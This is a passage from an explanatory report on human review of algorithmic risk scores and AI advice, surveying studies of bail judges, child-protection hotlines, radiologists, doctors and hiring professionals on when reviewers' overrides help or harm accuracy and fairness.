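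Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control regarding it, and that an effective overseer also has fitting intentions. If they are right, an office can't consistently deny its reviewer the means to check a file and then hold her responsible for failing to check it.

One reply is that control is rarely all or nothing. The reviewer who has ten minutes could perhaps have noticed the outdated payslip, and her manager's choice of bad software should not excuse her entirely. Sterz and colleagues accept that a reviewer and a deployer can both be responsible for the same risk. A reviewer who is sure that nobody will hold her to account may also pay less attention.

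Blame does not always fall on the most junior person involved. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber rather than a manager or an engineer, because the GDPR places its duties on the organisation that controls the processing. A company that is liable to regulators can still punish its own staff. The authority warns against leaving responsibility with the reviewer alone, and notes that people may blame her for harm caused by poor design or by the choice to use the algorithm at all.

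Suppose the welfare reviewer confirms a suspension and an honest tenant loses her home. If the office banned phone calls and expected reviewers to handle 50 files a day, most of the blame belongs to whoever set those rules. If the reviewer had an hour and the tenant's number but did not call, much of the blame belongs to the reviewer. Giving reviewers more time and authority protects applicants and makes it fairer to hold reviewers accountable.

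## What happened when officials and judges used risk scores

A reviewer who has enough time and authority still has to tell a wrong score from a right one. For many systems, the only published evidence of whether staff can do this is how often they depart from the score, which is seldom. At the Polish job centres that profiled unemployed people, staff changed fewer than one in 100 of the profiles, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019. In Catalonia, officials disagreed with about 3 per cent of the ratings from RisCanvi, which estimates prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, according to the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. An audit by the Eticas Foundation found that Spanish police kept 95 per cent of the ratings from VioGén, which estimates the risk that a woman's partner or former partner will attack her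 again.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Staff who rarely override a risk score may be deferring to a poor system, using a good one, or reaching the conclusions they would have reached alone. Checking the last possibility requires finding out what the same people decide when they cannot see the score, as researchers did in Dane County, Wisconsin.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how one county tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The PSA uses age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation.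 From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in 1,891 of these cases.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
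| Judge was more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge was harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge reached the recommended decision in 70 per cent of cases without seeing the PSA's recommendation, and showing it raised that share by less than six percentage points. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might therefore overestimate how much the judge relied on the PSA. The 95 per cent agreement in Spain is hard to interpret without a similar comparison.

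Agreement can also rise under pressures unrelated to the score's quality. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual practice, and the rate of misconduct among defendants hardly changed.

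### Mistakes that leave no record

To tell good overrides from bad ones, researchers need to know what would have happened under the other decision. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and detains 30. If 14 of the 70 commit new crimes, the court will probably find out, but nobody learns how many of the 30 would have committed crimes if released. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Child-protection agencies face the same problem because they may never learn what happened to a child whose case they did not investigate.

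The missing outcomes may also make judges harsher. A needless detention looks the same as a necessary one, so, as McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?*, a judge's mistake becomes visible only if she was lenient and something bad happened.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. If a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two equal groups and shows the judge scores only for the second, each group should contain about the same number, *N*, of people who would behave well if released.

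| | No score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 500 | 530 |
| Released and misbehaved | 200 | 190 |
| Detained, but would have behaved well | *N* − 500 | *N* − 530 |
| Total errors | *N* − 300 | *N* − 340 |

The judge's total number of errors can't be calculated because *N* is unknown. But subtracting one column from the other cancels *N*, so the score prevents 40 errors whatever *N* is. The method works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision, which is why defendants in Dane County were not supposed to know whether the judge had seen the score.

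Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real cases and found that the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The trial had no group in which the PSA alone determined the decision, so they calculated the range of error rates its recommendations could have produced. For missed court dates and new violent crime, the recommendations alone did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge had the PSA. They would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well without it.

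*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the county's final results, which show that the scores influenced decisions. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 per cent when it was not. Yet 28 per cent of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 per cent in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

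Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest two reasons. People with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones, so the PSA gave judges little useful information. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5 per cent of those arrested. If that is right, judges would have prevented little crime even if the scores and their use of them had been perfect.

### Child-abuse calls with the wrong scores

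The best evidence that reviewers catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-protection hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services, including the courts. If the score for the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home reaches 18, the tool marks the case for mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to close it.

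Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the model's inputs, so staff had been seeing wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with what staff did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch.

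Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. They overrode mistaken flags more often than chance would predict, but the difference was modest.

They did much better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30 per cent of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory mark were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

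De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked what social workers found when they visited. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This supports the staff's choices, but there are no such findings for families they did not investigate, which is the selective labels problem.

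The staff had several advantages. They had heard the caller, could look up the correct records themselves, and had learned the job before the tool existed. Future recruits will not have that last advantage. De-Arteaga and colleagues also think that staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Staff probably compensated for many wrong scores without recognising them as wrong, because they read the case for themselves. This protected individual children, but somebody still had to find and repair the database queries.

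The study also looks only at calculation errors, where the displayed score differs from the one the model should have produced. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child, so the 43 and 34 per cent figures cannot be used in the break-even calculation for human review.

Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied whether staff at the same hotline made the tool's decisions more or less equal. If staff had followed the scores alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. Their actual decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes this as workers reducing the tool's racial bias by overriding erroneous decisions. The smaller gap alone does not show that the overrides were correct, because that depends on which children were in danger, and the agency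 does not know this for the children it never visited.

### A randomised trial in child protection

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem by using hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families. Their trial took place in another US county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports. The teams have a few minutes for each report and investigate about 30 per cent. For a random selection of the 4,681 reports in the trial, they could consult a score from 1 to 20, similar to Allegheny's, which they were free to ignore. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of those decisions.

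Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups. With the score, the teams chose better which families to visit, investigating more children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer healthier children.

Notes from the meetings suggest that the teams did this because the score changed what they talked about. With the family's history condensed into a number, they focused more on things the model did not use, such as who lived in the home and what had changed recently. They were not following the score more closely, since children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. The improvement was concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

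One explanation is that the model predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years, while the team had to judge whether a visit would help. A child may be at high risk in a family that social workers already know well, where another investigation would change little.

The results on race are encouraging but less certain, because only 4 per cent of the children were Black. Without the score, the teams investigated Black children far more often than others, even after Grimon and Mills adjusted for risk. When they had the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and hospital records did not show a clear increase in harm.

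The trial showed that the score improved the social workers' decisions. The question that matters for human oversight is whether social workers using the score did better than the score would have done alone. For legal and practical reasons, the researchers could not let the score decide alone, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They conclude that the social workers probably did better, both in preventing harm and in treating groups equally. This conclusion is somewhat less certain than the finding that injuries fell, because it rests on a statistical estimate.

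### Recommendations as cover

Kentucky judges had risk ratings for decades before lawmakers told them how to use the ratings. In the spring of 2011, the state's tool rated 90 per cent of defendants as low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 per cent of that group without money bail. That June, a new law required judges to consider the ratings and recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

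According to The Intercept (2020), a study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail then rose by 13 percentage points. By early 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released on any terms rose by four points. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

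Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the rating. Judges saw only the risk category, which was moderate for a defendant with 13 points and high for one with 14. After June 2011, the defendant with 13 points received a recommendation of no money bail, while the one with 14 received no recommendation. Albright compared how judges treated defendants on either side of this cutoff before and after the law, and allowed for the roughly 20 per cent of earlier cases in which judges had not used the ratings. The recommendation by itself made lenient decisions 30 to 40 per cent more common near the cutoff.

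The judges had learned nothing new about these defendants. Albright argues that the recommendation made leniency safer for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the legislature's advice, and the legislature takes some of the blame. Albright mentions a similar result in immigration detention, where releases fell by half after US authorities removed release recommendations from their software, though the software's predictions changed at the same time.

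Albright measures which decisions judges made, not whether they were right, so the selective labels problem does not affect her results, but they also cannot show whether the additional releases were wise. Her results suggest that whoever writes the recommendations has a great deal of power over supposedly independent reviewers. Judges may also use a recommendation unevenly. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of this research, judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more.

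### Young defendants in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores influenced judges' sentencing. Defendants who just qualified to be recommended for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found that judges' use of the scores was "highly variable".

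To measure the effect on crime, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Because this method compares total reoffending across whole groups, it doesn't require guessing what any one prisoner would have done if free. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Total imprisonment for nonviolent crimes also stayed the same, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers.

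Age explains some of this. Young people reoffend more, so they receive higher scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac simulated how young defendants would have fared relative to older ones if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | With judges' overrides | With full compliance |
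|---|---|---|
| Probability of imprisonment | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

Many of these overrides would count as mistakes if reoffending were the only measure, but a judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence may agree entirely with the prediction and still think the sentence should reflect how much the defendant is to blame. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that full compliance would have reduced imprisonment overall, though it would also have lengthened sentences for the young.

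Virginia introduced risk scores for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those with high scores, but sentences became shorter on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political attack if someone they treated leniently reoffended, much as the recommendations in Kentucky may have done.

### Sixty-two judges

Bail decisions are a cleaner test of prediction than sentencing decisions, because bail judges are supposed to consider only whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

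A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases more people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores.

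The judge had detained some of those low scorers, so no one could observe how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. When a judge released almost everyone below a given score, the researchers could see how that whole group behaved. Where no judge did so, they extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100 per cent. The result depends on that extrapolation, though several other ways of making it gave similar answers. Without it, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent, depending on whether one assumes the best or the worst about the detained defendants.

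Angelova and colleagues estimate that the true share was 90 per cent. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. A reviewer who overrides at random reverses right and wrong outputs at the same rate, so she adds more errors than she corrects whenever the system is right more than half the time.

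The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm. A court could not have identified them by how often they overrode it, because both groups did so at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. The two groups differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, and the others attached more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

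This does not necessarily contradict the Dane County trial, in which the recommendations did worse than the judge, because the studies measure different things. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions, and Ben-Michael and colleagues counted unnecessary bail as an error. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so a harsh threshold could not count against their algorithm. A tool may rank people well and still make bad recommendations if its threshold is too harsh or too lenient. The PSA also seems to have ranked people poorly in Dane County, which would have made it easier for the judge to do better.

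### Should reviewers have less discretion?

The mid-Atlantic results make a good case for letting the score decide and forbidding most overrides. If judges had followed the algorithm while keeping their release rates the same, there would have been less misconduct. Alternatively, the city could have released more people with the same amount of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also cite research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, who found that hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees.

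A court that wanted to restrict the discretion of all but its best judges would struggle to identify the best ones. Even with about 610 cases per judge, the study's estimates were generally too imprecise to establish how well any particular judge performed. A welfare office with a dozen reviewers would have the same difficulty. If it must give all of them the same discretion, and most use it badly, the average applicant may be better off if none of them has it.

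Defendants also have an interest in consistency. Two people with the same record receive the same treatment under a rule, but a discretionary decision may depend on who is working that day and what that person heard an hour earlier. Critics of algorithms who dislike a rule can still read it and challenge it.

This argument is convincing when reviewers have little information that the system lacks. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually made their decision from a written report before speaking to the defendant or the lawyers, and the hearings lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the algorithm did not use, and the best judges used them well. But such limited information is a weak basis for overruling a prediction built from thousands of cases.

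The social workers were in a very different position, because Allegheny's staff had heard the caller describe the child and the teams in the randomised trial discussed each family together. A rule against overrides would have forced Allegheny to investigate every family that the faulty tool marked as mandatory, and to overlook many children whose scores were too low. In Dane County, it would have meant more needless cash bail. Anyone who forbids overrides therefore needs to be much surer that the software works, and needs somebody to watch for faults that reviewers would otherwise correct case by case.

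Human review seems to have helped in child protection and done harm in the mid-Atlantic city's bail court. Impact cannot explain the difference, because all these decisions have a high impact: they can put someone in jail or leave a child in danger. What the reviewers knew may partly explain it, but the evidence does not prove this, because the settings also differed in the quality of the scores, the time available and whether people decided alone or in groups.

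A rule could allow overrides only on certain grounds. The welfare office might let a reviewer release a flagged applicant if she can point to a relevant fact that the software did not have, such as a new payslip, but not because she finds the applicant's story plausible. This would block some random overrides while keeping the useful ones. The rule would not be enough by itself, because the weaker judges also relied on facts that the algorithm lacked, and chose the wrong ones. The office would have to work out which facts predict an error and teach its reviewers to look for them. Angelova and colleagues similarly suggest teaching judges to consider a defendant's finances when they set bail.

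Such a rule would also not suit decisions in which the score measures only part of what matters. A Virginia judge who is lenient toward a 19-year-old because of his youth has no new fact to report, since the score already includes his age. If lawmakers want youth to count as a reason for leniency, they should either say so in the sentencing rules or let judges depart from the score for that reason.

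In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that most research finds people unable to do the oversight these policies require. He thinks requiring human oversight gives agencies a false sense of security and makes faulty systems look acceptable. He does not want the software to decide alone either. He proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval before they start.

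The child-protection studies give reason to doubt that people fail at oversight everywhere, but they also support Green's demand for evidence, because nobody could have predicted from the job descriptions that social workers would use a score well and bail judges would use one badly. Getting that evidence takes time, and agencies do not always wait for it. Dane County went to unusual trouble to run a proper trial, but a memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), announced that from January 2020 the county would print the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody. The trial's final report, which showed no effect, came four years later.

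## What experiments show about people checking algorithms

Real overrides are hard to judge because outcomes are missing. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers can use cases with known answers and control when the advice is wrong. They can then measure whether people follow wrong advice, whether they override right advice, and whether a person and a system perform better together than either does alone. Someone who ignores the system altogether never follows its mistakes, but also doesn't benefit when it is right.

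### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. For each image, they chose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

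| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct over all 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Even the most experienced readers misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. All three groups also rejected about one in five correct suggestions. The suggestions were right 70 per cent of the time, so the inexperienced readers would have done better by copying every one, and the very experienced readers would have done about as well.

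This fits the break-even rule for human review. With 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones, a reader has to be at least 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to change a right one. The very experienced readers were about 2.6 times as likely, while the inexperienced ones were equally likely to do either.

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with how radiologists read the images without AI. Some of the 12 images might have misled the radiologists even without AI, but the gap is so large that difficult images are unlikely to explain all of it.

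A smaller experiment from July 2026 did make that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes how Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers examine 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. When the tool missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent. When it raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 39 per cent of the healthy cases, up from 21 per cent unaided.

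The readers seem to have treated a missing mark as reassurance, while a mark gave them something specific to examine and dismiss. Eye-tracking showed that they looked only slightly less at the missed cancers (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47), so some readers may have seen a cancer and convinced themselves it wasn't one. In the welfare office, a reviewer who opened the unflagged files might make the same mistake with the ten missed frauds.

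### Advice that fits a stereotype

The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people defer to algorithms more than to human experts. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm, so the researchers found no automation bias.

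This is compatible with the mammography results because the radiologists had no human adviser for comparison. They might have followed a respected colleague's wrong suggestions just as readily.

A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from software or a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, or following advice when it fits a stereotype. They did not find it in a third experiment, with Dutch civil servants. They suggested that the recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

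*‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock system for predicting crime, found that officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Such officers may well reject a faulty recommendation, but a fair system is unlikely to change a prejudiced officer's mind, and his override rate would not reveal the problem.

### Does the pair beat the better of the two?

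In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) compared people who could change a recommendation with people who could not. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could choose between a statistical model's prediction and another person's. The two predictions were almost identical, and the researchers described them as equally accurate on average.

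Participants who had to accept the model's prediction unchanged chose to use the model 66 per cent of the time. Letting participants adjust the prediction raised that share by 7 percentage points, but it also slightly increased the average error, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

The participants changed 63 per cent of the recommendations, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But they were slightly less likely to change recommendations with large errors (60 per cent, compared with 64 per cent of the rest), and they made smaller changes to them. They had the same nine facts about each student as the model, so when a student did far better than his background suggested, they could not tell from his profile that the prediction was badly wrong.

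*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of the results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
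| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 (not significantly above zero) |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI help than without it. But when the AI was better than the person, letting the person make the final decision usually led to worse results than letting the AI decide alone. The person and the AI together did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two.

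Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the software was right 73 per cent of the time at two tasks. When identifying fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and reached 69 per cent with the software, less than the software alone. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and reached 90 per cent with the software.

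This complicates the case for laws that require human review. Offices usually buy software because they expect it to outperform their staff, and when it does, the staff's changes tend to lower accuracy. Review could still help if the staff know things the software does not, as the social workers in the field studies did.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the pairs, because it measures each pair against whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, even if that score was lucky. The experiments also covered few ways of working together. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

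### Doctors advised by language models

Language models give advice in sentences, often with reasons and sources, which might make it easier to check than a score alone. Recent trials of this among professionals have mainly involved doctors. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, summarises three randomised trials.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did very well alone. In their 2025 trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. Everett and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI advice improved diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion. Neither of the two later trials found that doctors with the AI reliably did better than the AI alone.

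This matches the pattern in the older experiments. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much more capable, so their answers are harder for a doctor to improve.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of doctors who use such advice. Forty-six physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They changed wrong answers to right ones nearly five times as often as the reverse. This result supports using the model to help doctors, but a hospital that relies on doctors to catch the model's mistakes also needs to know how often they resisted its wrong advice. That depended heavily on whether the advice came with a convincing source.

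### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre that tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating. First, 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would work well or repay.

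Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third decided alone, a third had a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality, and the rest had a "fair" AI that did not. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

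| | Gender | Nationality |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | Preference for women disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | Favoured men | Discriminated against Italians |

Human oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. But even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore blame algorithm aversion, an excessive reluctance to follow algorithms, rather than automation bias.

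People can ignore an AI most of the time and still pick up its bias. In an invented example, a recruiter working alone picks the woman in 55 of 100 pairs made up of a man and a woman. She then gets an AI that always recommends the man. If she takes its advice in 20 pairs and decides the other 80 as before, she picks the woman in only 44, so her choices now slightly favor men.

The researchers also held interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the experiment. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. Thirteen people are too small a group to show how common this attitude is, but it is unsurprising among paid employees. A company that wants its recruiters to resist a discriminatory system probably has to tell them so. The volunteers asked for clearer guidance on when to override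 the system and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

### The input fallacy

The fair AI in this experiment was fair only in that the researchers had removed gender and nationality from its inputs. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) is named for the mistaken belief that leaving out such characteristics is enough to keep an algorithm from discriminating. American fair lending law has traditionally scrutinised the inputs to a lending decision. Gillis simulated a lender that learned from Boston mortgage data, and argues that scrutinising inputs fails with machine learning.

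One reason is that a model can often infer the information the lender removed. Income, address and borrowing history may together reveal much about someone's race, even if none of them does alone. Another reason is that removing a characteristic can make unequal results worse. If women repay more often than men with otherwise identical files, a model without data on gender will assign both the same risk and overcharge the women.

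Goel (2025) reports an audit of about 80,000 personal loans made through a US online platform. The platform's model left out protected characteristics, as lenders do to comply with the law, yet it overestimated the risk of lending to women. Men and Black borrowers received relatively favourable prices, so the errors did not simply follow the usual patterns of disadvantage, and nobody could have found them by reading the list of inputs.

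Gillis proposes that regulators test outcomes instead of inputs, for example by checking whether borrowers in similar situations pay similar prices. The regulator must then decide which borrowers count as similar, which is as much a political question as a statistical one. But a regulator that checks only inputs also takes a position on that question, and does not have to defend its position.

*On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that leaving out group information may reduce unequal treatment when software decides alone, but may fail to reduce it, or even increase it, when the software advises a biased person. For example, a loan officer who wrongly believes that women are worse at repaying may mark every woman down if she knows that the score ignores gender. She has less reason to do this if the score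 already takes gender into account.

In *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"*, an article for the corporate governance institute ECGI, Gillis argues that regulators should assess the final decisions that people and software produce together. Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act require a human to make the final decision in many cases, but their tests for bias concentrate on the software. In the welfare office, assessing final decisions would mean counting both flags and suspensions by district.

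The experiment in Italy and Germany supports that conclusion, since a fair AI did not produce fair decisions about nationality. It gives less support to the mechanism in the mathematical model. The professionals' own preferences had about as much influence whether they used the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI, so removing gender and nationality did not seem to increase the influence of their prejudices.

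### Explanations and confidence displays

Designers often try to help reviewers by showing the reasons for an output. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but it involved only four radiologists. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference across their much larger set of experiments, and explanations did not affect the Dutch police officers' trust either. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not solve the problem.

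An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, when physicians thought that a cited source supported the model's answer, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without such a source. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent. The second effect was larger, so by these figures citations improve overall accuracy only if the model gives correct advice to physicians who were wrong at least 1.3 times as often as it gives incorrect advice to physicians who were right. The physicians themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so this is not a clean test of adding citations.

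Explanations may work better when people learn the correct answer afterwards. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the papers behind Vaccaro's results in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. When people had explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, the person and algorithm together tended to beat the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.3). With explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, and the favourable estimate rests on only 24 results, so something else about those experiments could explain the difference.

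If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations will help welfare reviewers more than bail judges, because reviewers can check a flag against a payslip, while judges rarely get such feedback.

Displaying the system's confidence level to reviewers made no significant difference in Vaccaro's analysis either. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, that showing the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, but his experiment did not test this. The Nottingham readers' tool displayed a suspicion score for each area it marked, which may have helped them dismiss false alarms. The scores could not help with cancers the tool had missed, because it gave no score for unmarked areas.

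### Training, time and accountability

Experience protects people somewhat against wrong suggestions. The most experienced radiologists resisted them best, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found that more experienced and more confident professionals relied less on AI. The same independence can lead them to reject good advice. Experience also takes years to acquire, and a training course can't replace it.

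Training that focuses on a system's weak points is more promising. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and others in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance in a control task. General warnings seem to achieve less, since the recruiters and bankers who knew that their AI could discriminate followed it as much as those with a fair AI. The warning did not specify which of the 12 choices to reconsider.

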